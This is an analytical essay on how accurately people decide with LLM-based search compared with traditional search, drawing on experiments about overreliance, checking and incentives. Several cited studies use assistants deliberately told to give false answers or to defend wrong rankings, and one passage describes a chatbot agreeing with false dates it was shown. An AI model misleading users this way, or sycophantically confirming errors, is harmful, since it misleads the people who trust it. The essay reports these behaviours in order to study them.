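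Test questions can also be too easy in one respect, because they are usually complete and have one agreed answer, while real users leave things out. Someone who asks for an SUV's cargo space without mentioning the rear seats may get the right figure for a different question. So a test score could be lower or higher than the accuracy people get in daily use, and it's hard to predict which.

Search Engine Land applied the 9% error rate to Google's more than five trillion searches a year and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. The calculation wrongly assumes that every search produces an AI summary and that people's searches are as difficult as SimpleQA's questions. Many searches produce no summary, and many are just a way to reach a familiar website.

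#### Scores that aren't probabilities

Some tests don't measure the share of right answers. On HealthBench, an answer earns points for each thing that doctors wanted it to include and loses points for things they wanted it to avoid. AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available accuracy points. Agnoli and colleagues found that 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors, so the score doesn't mean that the Overviews were wrong almost half the time. Whether an omission leads to a bad decision depends on what the summary left out and what the reader already knew.

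The scores are more useful for comparing tools with each other. AI Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. OpenAI reports 55.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026, before any adjustment for length. The two tests used slightly different questions, but the answers were similar in length (roughly 280 words for the Overviews and 1,764 characters for Sol), so length probably doesn't fully explain the gap. The choice of AI tool can therefore matter a good deal, and an error rate for AI Overviews shouldn't be applied to AI search in general. OpenAI also thinks the best models are near the limit of what they can score on HealthBench. If so, even an excellent answer would score far below 100%.

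### When both tools use the same bad page

People using links may read the same misleading page that the model used, so traditional search might not have prevented a wrong answer. The comparison so far has left out this possibility. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results for the same health question. Xu and colleagues found that 70.2% of the websites cited in a summary also appeared on the first page of results.

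Even if the model's accuracy stays the same, which tool is better can depend on how well people using traditional search do on the questions the model gets wrong. Suppose the model answers 91 of 100 questions correctly and its users always follow it. People using traditional search get 95% of those 91 questions right. If they also get 90% of the other nine right, their overall accuracy is about 95%, almost four points higher than the AI users'. But if bad pages mislead most of them too, so that they get only 30% of the nine right, their overall accuracy is about 89%, about two points lower than the AI users'.

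An example from December 2025 falls in between. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won, and the AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won. Someone using ordinary results could have found the same post and believed it. But they would probably also have seen previews of a match that hadn't started, which would have made the mistake obvious.

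It isn't clear which tool leads people to better pages overall. Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited in health summaries scored slightly lower than the top five search results on four of six measures of credibility. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for trending searches, with average credibility scores of 0.73 for websites cited in summaries and 0.65 for those in ordinary results. The results may differ partly because Agnoli and colleagues scored individual pages on criteria such as qualified authors and disclosed funding, while Xu and colleagues used ratings that mostly applied to whole websites. Social media also made up 41% of the links in ordinary results for trending searches, compared with 14% in the summaries.

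### The value of time and the cost of mistakes

A less accurate tool can still be the better choice if it saves enough time. In the car experiment, LLM-based search saved 1.8 minutes per pair. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, that is worth 60 cents. If T is the value of the time saved and V is the cost of a wrong decision, both in dollars, the formula becomes:

break-even accuracy = (s − r − T/V) / (a − r)

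With the values from the hard car pair and a mistake that costs $10, the model now needs to be right 87% of the time instead of 93%. If a mistake costs $2, 63% is enough. If it costs $1,000, the time saved hardly matters, and the model needs to be right 92.9% of the time. So it can be reasonable to use an AI tool to choose a film but not a car.

Users could also use the time they save to check answers. If a check takes as long as a full traditional search, they could check about half of the AI's answers and still take no longer than people who use only traditional search. If they check answers at random and go with what they find, their accuracy moves closer to that of traditional search, whether it started higher or lower, so the break-even accuracy stays at 93%. It falls only if they check wrong answers more often than right ones. If they checked half of the wrong answers and a tenth of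 the right ones, the break-even accuracy would be 88%, and the average decision would take about two minutes.

These calculations weight every mistake on a question equally, which is reasonable when choosing between two similar cars but not for many other decisions. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency on 94.9% of the 413 questions that tested this. That percentage counts the other 21 answers the same whether they failed to flag an emergency or sent someone to hospital unnecessarily.

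Suppose one tool leads to the right decision 95% of the time, and all its mistakes are missed emergencies. Another leads to the right decision 85% of the time, and all its mistakes are unnecessary visits to a doctor. The second tool makes three times as many mistakes, but it is better if a missed emergency is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

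## Why do users accept wrong answers?

How accurate a model needs to be depends partly on how many users still decide correctly when it is wrong. In the car experiment, none of the 27 people who got a wrong answer decided correctly, and none asked about the doubtful figure again. But that was a small group and a single mistake. Later experiments tested several thousand people on mistakes that the researchers had planted or could predict. These experiments can show how a false statement leads to a wrong choice and what prevents it, but not which tool is better, because none had a comparison group using traditional search.

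One explanation is that users accept wrong answers because the answers arrive complete, carry few signs of their quality, and take time to check, and because users have learned to trust the tool from its earlier correct answers. The evidence for the first three reasons is fairly good, though some of it is indirect. The last reason, learned trust, looks doubtful.

### A finished answer replaces "I don't know"

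When people search through links and find nothing useful, they know they have no answer, but a model almost always supplies one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether this makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and could always decline to answer. Some were also given advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got nearly all of these questions wrong.

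In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. The effect was just as large when the model's advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do (35% without AI, 1% with it). In a later experiment that also measured confidence, people with AI got fewer questions right than people without it (10% compared with 28%) but were more confident on average (76 compared with 30). So the model filled gaps in people's memory and also replaced some answers they would have got right.

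Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was bad. That is true if we judge by the outcome, but participants didn't know the advice was bad. When the researchers put the questions to three leading models, including GPT-5.5, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect a correct answer.

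In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people reasoning and knowledge puzzles and an optional chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. According to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted 73.2% of the wrong answers and overruled 19.7%.

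These results don't show that accepting the answers was a poor strategy. People gained 25 points when the chatbot was right and lost 15 when it was wrong, so a chatbot that was right on 38% of the puzzles would leave them no worse off than thinking alone. It would have to be right much more often to match a list of links that leads 93% of people to the right car.

Neither experiment shows that completeness itself persuades people, because neither compared a finished answer with the same facts left for the user to put together. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In four experiments with between 123 and 420 people each, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability. They then got advice on five of them from an assistant that the researchers had told which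 answer to support. In the third experiment, the last piece of advice was always wrong and concerned a question that the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. A single sentence naming the wrong answer changed 17% of people's minds, while a conversation of up to five minutes changed 42%. Giving reasons therefore adds a lot to the effect of simply stating an answer.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected activity logs that show how a finished answer gets into people's work. They gave 77 people a GPT-4 chatbot with planted errors and 15 minutes for each of three kinds of task. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The summary task contained 11 altered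 facts, and the trip task contained 20 false details.

In the trip task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little. People who kept few errors pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the pasted text. They also tended to read the task closely before using the chatbot. In the ranking task, the more reliant users went back to the chatbot for each item, while the others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.

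These are correlations, since participants chose how to work. A bored participant might paste more and check less. Liu and colleagues also assigned each stretch of activity the participant's error score for the whole task, so they couldn't link a particular paste to a particular mistake.

### Wrong answers look much like right ones

Accepting most answers would do little harm if users checked the wrong ones more often. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no significant difference in how much people checked an LLM's right and wrong answers when the answers did not indicate the model's uncertainty. Some kinds of uncertainty indicator did lead people to check wrong answers more than right ones.

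Users can sometimes tell right answers from wrong ones, however. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people estimated how likely each possible answer was before and after a conversation with an LLM. They moved towards the model's guess whether it was right or wrong, but less when it was wrong. Someone who first gave the guess a 50% chance would have ended at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. The conversations raised accuracy from about 56% to about 70%, but users would have reached 75% by copying every answer the model gave.

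People's ability to tell good answers from bad seems to depend on what they already know. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments to see whether the assistant was more persuasive when it supported the true answer. The difference was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer, and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The analysis wasn't planned in advance, but the result fits the common-sense view that people need some knowledge to recognise a false argument. People usually search for things they don't know, which is where they are worst at judging the answers.

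People who notice a problem may still accept a wrong answer. Nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long time, then typed a question to the chatbot, and still ended up with many of its errors. The chatbot had put matches near the top of the list for the moon, and one person asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" The researchers had told the model to defend its ranking. One participant discussed the disagreement with it and reported that "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues infer that such users sensed a mistake but didn't look for outside evidence. That they sensed a mistake is a guess, because the study recorded pauses and typing, not thoughts, but the follow-up questions support it.

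### Checking takes time

The clearest evidence about the effort of checking comes from Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They asked 917 people in the US and UK nine questions each about news videos on the Louvre robbery, the Olympics and the Titan submersible. They randomly varied whether the videos were short (under a minute) or long (one to five minutes). They also randomly varied whether people had only the videos, a helpful AI assistant as well, or an assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then deceptive in the third. This last assistant, based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gave false answers about 90% of the time in the third round.

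The table shows accuracy for long videos, worked out from the percentages and differences that the researchers report.

| | Watched the relevant segment | Didn't watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant | 81% | 17% |

The assistant's help raised scores by 35 points among people who hadn't watched the segment but by only 7 points among people who had. Its deception lowered their scores by 32 and 5 points, respectively. The pattern was similar for short videos. Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 with every tool, so people the assistant had misled felt about as sure as everyone else.

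Participants chose whether to watch, so the two columns may compare different sorts of people. Some who skipped the segment may have already known the answer, since one question asked where the 1896 Olympics took place. The assistant also changed how many people watched. Comparing everyone who had long videos, whether or not they watched, avoids this problem. In that group, a little over 40% of answers were correct with the deceptive assistant, compared with more than 70% with videos alone. The way the researchers divided the participants therefore doesn't fully explain the loss, which is still about 30 points.

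The experiment varied the length of the videos at random, and people checked less when checking took longer. In the third round, people with the helpful assistant answered 59% of the questions about long videos by asking it without opening a video, compared with 42% for short videos. But time is only part of the explanation, because people with the deceptive assistant took about 40% of their answers straight from it even when a check took less than a minute.

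Some people did become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant segment for 15.7% of answers when it was deceptive, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. These checks used up the time the assistant would have saved. People with the deceptive assistant took 1.5% longer than people with only the videos, while those with the helpful one finished 15% faster.

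### Trust is high from the start

The video experiment is consistent with the idea that good answers gradually build trust. With long videos and a helpful assistant, the share of answers that came from the assistant alone rose from 37% in the first round to 59% in the third. But people may have learned that asking was quicker. And since the deceptive assistant always gave two rounds of good answers first, we can't tell whether people would have been more careful with a tool that made mistakes from the start.

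In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant's earlier mistakes measurably reduced people's reliance on it only when people were told about them. The assistant was either right in all four of the first conversations or wrong in all four, and then wrong in the fifth. Half of the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Among them, the assistant changed 67% of people's minds in the fifth conversation if it had been right until then, and 21% if it had been wrong. Among participants who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

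Correct answers didn't add much trust either, because trust was already high. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the assistant persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. A fairer comparison, which adjusted for how often the assistant had been right, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, but the researchers added it after seeing the data. The rate for human advisers, who were other participants, started at 50% and did not change.

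This matters for the car experiment, where the one hard pair came after four routine ones. If trust in AI starts high, people might have accepted the wrong cargo figure just as readily on the first pair. Nobody has tested this with cars. A conversation about physics with a persuasive assistant is also quite different from a quick request for a measurement.

People can also rely on a tool they say they don't trust. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who had just learned that the assistant had been wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Yet it persuaded 61% of them in the final conversation, about a question they had been very unsure of, probably because they had nothing better to go on. Surveys of trust in AI may therefore understate how much people use its answers.

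### How often do people recover?

The recovery rates in these experiments range from 0% to 81%.

| Experiment | Situation | Right despite a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Car experiment | Hard pair | 0% |
| Jones and colleagues | Unsure of own answer, assistant right four times before | 4% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Film details, no money at stake | 7–11% |
| Møller and colleagues | Long videos, segment not watched | 17% |
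| Shaw and Nave | Puzzles, wrong answers overruled | 20% |
| Jones and colleagues | Sure of own answer, assistant wrong four times, no feedback | 52% |
| Jones and colleagues | The same, with feedback | 79% |
| Møller and colleagues | Long videos, segment watched | 81% |

Only the largest differences mean much, because the studies measured slightly different things. The video figures include people who never asked the assistant and some answers on which it was right. If everyone who hadn't watched the segment followed the assistant when it was right, only about 8% of them recovered when it was wrong. The puzzle figure counts rejections of a wrong answer, even if the person then gave another wrong answer. In the rows from Jones and colleagues, participants had already chosen the right answer and only had to stick to it, whereas people who search usually have no answer yet.

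The planted errors also sounded unusually confident because Møller and colleagues told the models never to hedge. Real errors might come with more signs of doubt. But the planted errors were much more frequent than real ones, which gave users more chances to notice that something was wrong. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

Prior knowledge makes the most consistent difference. Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were right and 50% confident resisted a false argument 18% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were right and 90% confident. But confidence is a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as experts in a subject were no better at resisting false arguments about it, while people who enjoy thinking hard were slightly better.

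A visible contradiction helps users reject a wrong answer when the model can't explain it away. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but the assistant sometimes had to argue for day 5. It abandoned that position in 54% of those conversations. Across the experiments, the assistant persuaded 71% of the people who disagreed with it when it kept its position and 8% when it abandoned it. Abandoning the position may not explain the whole difference, since the assistant tended to do so with people who pushed back.

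Feedback raised recovery from 52% to 79%, but participants got that feedback immediately and from a source they had no reason to doubt. Someone who buys the wrong SUV may never find out, since few owners compare their car with the one they didn't buy.

### Do people check when accuracy pays?

Participants in most of these experiments had little at stake. Liu and colleagues paid a flat $25, though they warned that careless work might reduce it. Jones and colleagues offered course credit or an hourly rate, with nothing extra for correct answers. If people accept wrong answers only because they don't care about the task, paying them for accuracy should sharply raise the recovery rates.

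People reject wrong answers more often when they are offered a bonus and given immediate feedback, but still less than half the time. In a 450-person version of a puzzle experiment, half the participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, we can't tell how much each contributed.

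Marcoccia and colleagues separately tested whether money improved accuracy. In three of their experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people with AI advice, the stakes raised accuracy from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. In the second of these experiments, the stakes also reduced how often people asked for advice, from 5.3 of the six questions to 4.5. But they still did worse than people without AI, who got 27% right with the same money at stake. Participants had little except their memory of the film to check the advice against, so the money might have helped more if they could have looked up the answer.

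In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), paying raters for accuracy did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance. Raters without AI did improve on the items the model got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, though this was only just significant. Extra effort can therefore help on questions the AI gets wrong, at least when people work without it.

The objection therefore explains some of the overreliance but not most of it, at least for small sums. With only a few cents at stake, none of these experiments shows what people do when a mistake would cost them thousands of dollars, as it could when they buy a car.

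Stronger incentives can also make people too suspicious of AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants could earn bonuses for solving tasks themselves. They relied on the AI in 10% of cases with a bonus and 45% of cases without one. But the bonuses also reduced reliance on the AI where it was better than people. Some participants claimed the bonus and then submitted the AI's answer.

If an incentive also led users to reject some correct answers, that could easily cancel its benefit on the hard car pair. If the incentive raised the share of users who caught mistakes from 20% to 42%, and everyone still followed correct answers, the break-even accuracy would fall from 91% to 88%. If it also led 3% of users to reject correct answers, the break-even accuracy would instead rise to 93%.

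## Does the pattern hold for other factual questions?

In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people did about equally well with LLM-based and traditional search on routine pairs, but much worse with LLM-based search on the hard one. Experiments on other factual questions mostly find similar average accuracy with the two tools. Where researchers give separate results for different questions, the averages are usually similar because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

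### Combining information and finding exact details

In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to use Google or Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web before it writes an answer. Participants read five short stories about people in rural and regional areas and completed eight tasks. In one story, a man who uses a wheelchair can't afford the travel he needs to look for work. Participants had to list what would determine whether he could get a payment called Mobility Allowance, and find a phone number for him to call, given that he struggles with English.

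Copilot users scored 68.2% on average and Google users 65.9%, but the results varied a lot from task to task.

| Task | Copilot | Google | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the service for aged care applications | 84% | 58% | Yes |
| List the criteria for Mobility Allowance | 4.67 of 6 | 3.43 of 6 | Yes |
| Find two physiotherapy clinics that offer telehealth | 1.47 of 2 | 1.40 of 2 | No |
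| Find two nearby aged care providers | 1.20 of 2 | 1.12 of 2 | No |
| Identify a travel subsidy for a patient | 86% | 80% | No |
| Give the name and address of a nearby mental health centre | 53% | 69% | No |
| Give the right phone number for Mobility Allowance | 64% | 79% | No |
| Give contact details for the travel subsidy agency | 40% | 50% | No |

The last three tasks ask for exact contact details. If partly correct answers count as half, Copilot users averaged 53% on these tasks and Google users 67%. On the other five tasks, Copilot users averaged 77% and Google users 65%. Copilot's two-point lead overall therefore combines a 12-point lead on those five tasks with a 14-point deficit on the contact-detail tasks.

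This grouping comes from looking at the results, and none of the three losses is certain. For the phone number, the 95% confidence interval runs from 33 points worse with Copilot to 3 points better. But the split is plausible, because a list of criteria can draw on several pages and still be useful if one item is missing, while a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. Local information doesn't seem to be a problem in itself, since Copilot users did at least as well as Google users at finding nearby aged care providers.

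The scoring also favoured Copilot. Simmich and colleagues gave points for correct information and took none away for mistakes, so someone could gain points by pasting in a long list of criteria even if some were wrong. Copilot users wrote much longer answers (a median of 158 characters, compared with 65). The scoring could therefore explain part of their advantage on that task, but not why they did worse on phone numbers, where giving several numbers would also have helped them.

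An older experiment shows a similar problem with exact details. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) randomly assigned 95 people in the United States to use either a search tool built on Google or a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. One task was to list five websites, with links, for booking a flight between Phoenix and Cincinnati. Both groups got almost full marks when any flight-booking site counted (9.81 out of 10 with the chatbot and 9.74 with Google). But most of the chatbot users' links went to homepages. When the researchers counted only links that led to flights between the two cities, chatbot users scored 5.00 and Google users 8.88. A traveller who lands on a homepage only has to do a little extra typing, so this problem matters less than a wrong phone number would.

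### Where people using links go wrong

People also did much better with LLM-based search on a question that most Google users got wrong. In *A New Era of Online Search?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) had about 1,500 people in the United States choose the best of three smartphones or the best of three theme parks, using criteria the researchers set in advance. They randomly assigned people to ChatGPT or Google as their main tool but let them visit other websites. According to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, 59% of ChatGPT users chose the right theme park, compared with 39% of Google users.

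People guessing among three parks would be right 33% of the time, so searching with Google helped very little. The institute says this is because the relevant information about theme parks was harder to find. The car buyers in the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues had an easier task because many of them found a page that listed both cars' measurements. Because people did so badly with links, ChatGPT would have needed to be right only 39% of the time to match Google if everyone had followed its answer, compared with 93% on the hard car pair.

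ChatGPT users still made the wrong choice 41% of the time. Only 12% of them visited another website, compared with 73% of Google users. The 41% could include both people whom ChatGPT misled and people who got a correct answer but chose another park, so it doesn't measure overreliance.

People using links can also make mistakes when the answer is easy to find. Xu, Feng and Chen asked participants for the name of the first woman in space and her age at the time. Every chatbot user got full marks, while Google users averaged 8.19 out of 10. Google's first result contained the answer (Valentina Tereshkova, aged 26), but the page mentioned several people, and participants often picked the wrong name. Google users with a doctorate did as well as chatbot users, and those with less education did worse. The education groups were small, but the result fits the idea that an LLM helps most when the hard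 part is reading a page correctly.

Satisfaction with a search tool is a poor guide to accuracy. Better results didn't make people prefer the AI tool. Participants in the theme park experiment said they would rather use Google for future searches, which the institute attributes partly to habit. In Queensland, willingness to adopt Copilot was 0.87 points lower on a nine-point scale than willingness to adopt Google. In the car experiment, people were much happier with the LLM tool, although it misled many of them.

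### When the model is wrong

In their third task, Xu, Feng and Chen asked participants to check three statements about the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. The first gave the dates as 7 to 15 December, but the summit ended on the 18th. Chatbot users scored 5.83 out of 10 on this task and Google users scored 8.37. Most of the chatbot users (71%) marked the false dates as true.

As in the car experiment, the answer depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the statement was true, the chatbot said yes and repeated the wrong dates, but it gave the right dates when they asked when the conference took place. Copying a statement into a chatbot is the natural way to check it, so a chatbot that tends to agree with what it is shown is least useful for checking facts. Newer models may correct more of these mistakes.

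Across all three tasks, chatbot users averaged 8.55 and Google users 8.77, which the researchers describe as no significant difference. But chatbot users scored 1.8 points higher on the task about the first woman in space and 2.5 points lower on the Copenhagen statements. Another task with the same result as the one about the first woman in space would have given chatbot users the higher overall average.

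*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence on how such averages arise, because the researchers recorded whether the model was right on each claim. Three groups of 16 people judged whether 20 claims were true, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons." The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool others. The first group read a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which had been given ten Wikipedia passages. The second group read the ten passages, and the third saw only the claim.

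| | Model's explanation | Wikipedia passages | Claim only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 74% | 73% | 59% |
| Claims the model got right | 87% | 79% | 61% |
| Claims the model got wrong | 35% | 54% | 49% |
| Minutes per claim | 1.0 | 2.5 | |

The explanations saved a lot of time and left average accuracy almost unchanged. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had nothing to read. Participants also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests they weren't checking the wrong ones more carefully.

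These results supply all the numbers that the break-even formula needs, measured on the same claims. The uptake rate is 87%, the recovery rate is 35%, and accuracy with passages is 73%, so the break-even accuracy is

(0.73 − 0.35) / (0.87 − 0.35) = 73%

With the Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims, only slightly above the threshold, which is why the two groups did about equally well. The tie therefore depends on the model's error rate. Without the passages, GPT-3.5 was right on only 59.5% of the claims. If users had treated those answers the same way, about 66% of their decisions would have been correct, 7 points lower than with the passages. With a model that was right on 95% of the claims, 84% of decisions would have been correct, 11 points higher than with GPT-3.5 and the passages.

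People might not treat a better model's answers the same way, though. When people judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 called a claim about the death and burial of the judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave facts that supported it. If newer models contradict themselves less often, they will make fewer errors, but users may catch a smaller share of those that remain. That would hardly matter, because even if users caught none, a model that was right 95% of the time would lead to 83% accuracy on these claims.

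The passages are also an imperfect substitute for traditional search. Readers didn't have to write a query or choose which pages to open, but they couldn't look for anything else. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed to reach a verdict. The model's accuracy on those claims was 68%, compared with 80% on the others, and people who read the passages did worse on them too. Some of the model's errors came from missing evidence that readers didn't have either, which helps to explain why the passages led to only 54% accuracy on claims the model got wrong.

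Si and colleagues also showed people two explanations from the model, one of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it had been right. Because the model was usually right, the drop outweighs the gain, and average accuracy comes to about 69%. With a less accurate model, two-sided explanations could have been the better choice.

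### When sources conflict or mislead

In a later version of their paper, Xu, Feng and Chen conclude that ChatGPT performs worst when people have to explore widely to resolve conflicting information. But conflicting information is a problem for traditional search too, so traditional search doesn't always do better in these cases.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes several questions that both chatbots and AI summaries tend to get wrong. One is which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A 2001 study showed this for bottlenose dolphins, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many sources say elephants were first. Another is which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. Recent statistics point to Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranks Venezuela higher. In either case,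 someone with a list of links could easily open a page with the wrong answer.

Yazan and colleagues found that sources disagreed most about the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Participants could consult any source, and they got this question wrong most often. The researchers count 2009 as correct because of a decision in France. They reject 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, because Estonia didn't frame it as a human right. Someone who answered 2000 may have found the right facts but read the question differently. When sources conflict, some apparent errors can therefore be disagreements about what the question means.

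In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave 22 people in Germany a search engine and a GPT-3.5 chatbot, side by side, and asked them whether each of four medical treatments works. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical studies. Participants answered before and after searching and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

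| Question | Correct answer | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Do antioxidants help with female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Does traction help with low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

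On the last two questions, searching made people less accurate and much more confident, even with links. On the question about traction, 21 of the 22 people used the search engine, alone or with the chatbot, and only three people ended up with the right answer. On all four questions, people moved towards thinking the treatment works. One possible reason is that pages and chatbot answers about a treatment tend to describe its benefits, but four questions are too few to test this.

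People who used only the search engine were right 77% of the time, those who used only the chatbot 76%, and those who used both 47%. The lower figure doesn't show that using both tools is harmful, because participants chose their own tools and used both most often on the two questions that most people got wrong. If accuracy had depended only on the question, people who used both would have been right about 50% of the time, close to the actual figure. The same calculation gives 67% for the search engine alone and 82% for the chatbot alone. The search engine therefore did slightly better than expected and the chatbot slightly worse, but with only 26 and 17 searches in these groups, the differences could easily be chance.

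How people checked depended on the tool. Participants often judged search results by their source or date, or compared several pages. Only one of the 17 searches that used just the chatbot involved any checking that the researchers counted. That person asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim and got the right answer as a result. Across all the searches, however, people who checked were no more likely to be right than people who didn't (r = 0.03). Checking a misleading answer against a page that makes the same mistake will only make someone more confident in it.

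### Equal averages on easier questions

Some ties probably do mean that both tools worked well. *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Bing with Bing Chat, which writes answers with citations. People made less effort with Bing Chat and had a better experience. Yazan and colleagues report that participants performed equally well with both across 24 tasks, although they felt more successful with Bing Chat. Khodakov, who appears to describe the same experiment, writes that people looked only at the generated answer in 53% of Bing Chat searches. If they checked so little and still did as well as with Bing, the answers were probably right about as often as people using links were, as on the routine car pairs.

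The largest experiment with separate chatbot and search groups on political facts also found little difference, though it measured beliefs, not decisions. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They randomly assigned people to use a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Before and after the research, participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics.

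Both tools helped people tell true statements from false ones. In the researchers' statistical model, researching a topic widened the gap between people's agreement with true statements and with false ones by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine widened it by another 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, but the interval extends well beyond that in both directions. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The study found no clear difference between the tools, but it didn't establish that they are equally effective.

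In a follow-up with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's existing view or to argue for a randomly chosen one. Neither instruction noticeably changed how well people told true statements from false ones. Assistants did talk people into wrong answers in other experiments, but those assistants had to defend a particular false answer, while GPT-4o could argue for a political view without stating anything false.

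| Experiment | AI tool | People | Questions | AI result | Traditional search result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmich and colleagues | Copilot | 97 | Eight health service tasks | 68.2% | 65.9% |
| Kaiser and colleagues | ChatGPT | About 1,500, including the smartphone task | Best of three theme parks | 59% | 39% |
| Xu, Feng and Chen | GPT-3.5 | 95 | Three search tasks | 8.55 of 10 | 8.77 of 10 |
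| Si and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 32 | True or false claims | 74% | 73% |
| Mayerhofer and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 22, who chose their own tools | Four health questions | 76% | 77% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral | 1,147 | Belief in political statements | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People were usually faster with AI, but the time saved varied widely. Reading an explanation took 60% less time than reading Wikipedia passages, and the three tasks set by Xu, Feng and Chen took 39% less time with the chatbot. Researching two political topics took only about 9% less time (17.9 minutes compared with 19.8). AI probably saves the most time when one reply is enough, and less when people want to explore a subject.

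People may also learn less from faster answers. According to Digital Today, an eight-day experiment published in 2026 by researchers at Georgia Tech, the University of Michigan and elsewhere suggests that people learn less when they look things up with ChatGPT than with Google. In *From Search to Dialogue* (2026), 120 people who used both tools were more satisfied with their learning when using ChatGPT. The two experiments used different tasks, but together they suggest that people may not notice if they are learning less.

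### What newer models would change

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 or 2024, some of which were already behind the best available. Before their experiment, Simmich and colleagues pasted the tasks into several AI search tools and found that all the subscription tools were substantially more accurate than the free ones. They used Copilot because they couldn't buy everyone a subscription and it didn't require an account. People with a better tool might well have outperformed Google users by more than two points.

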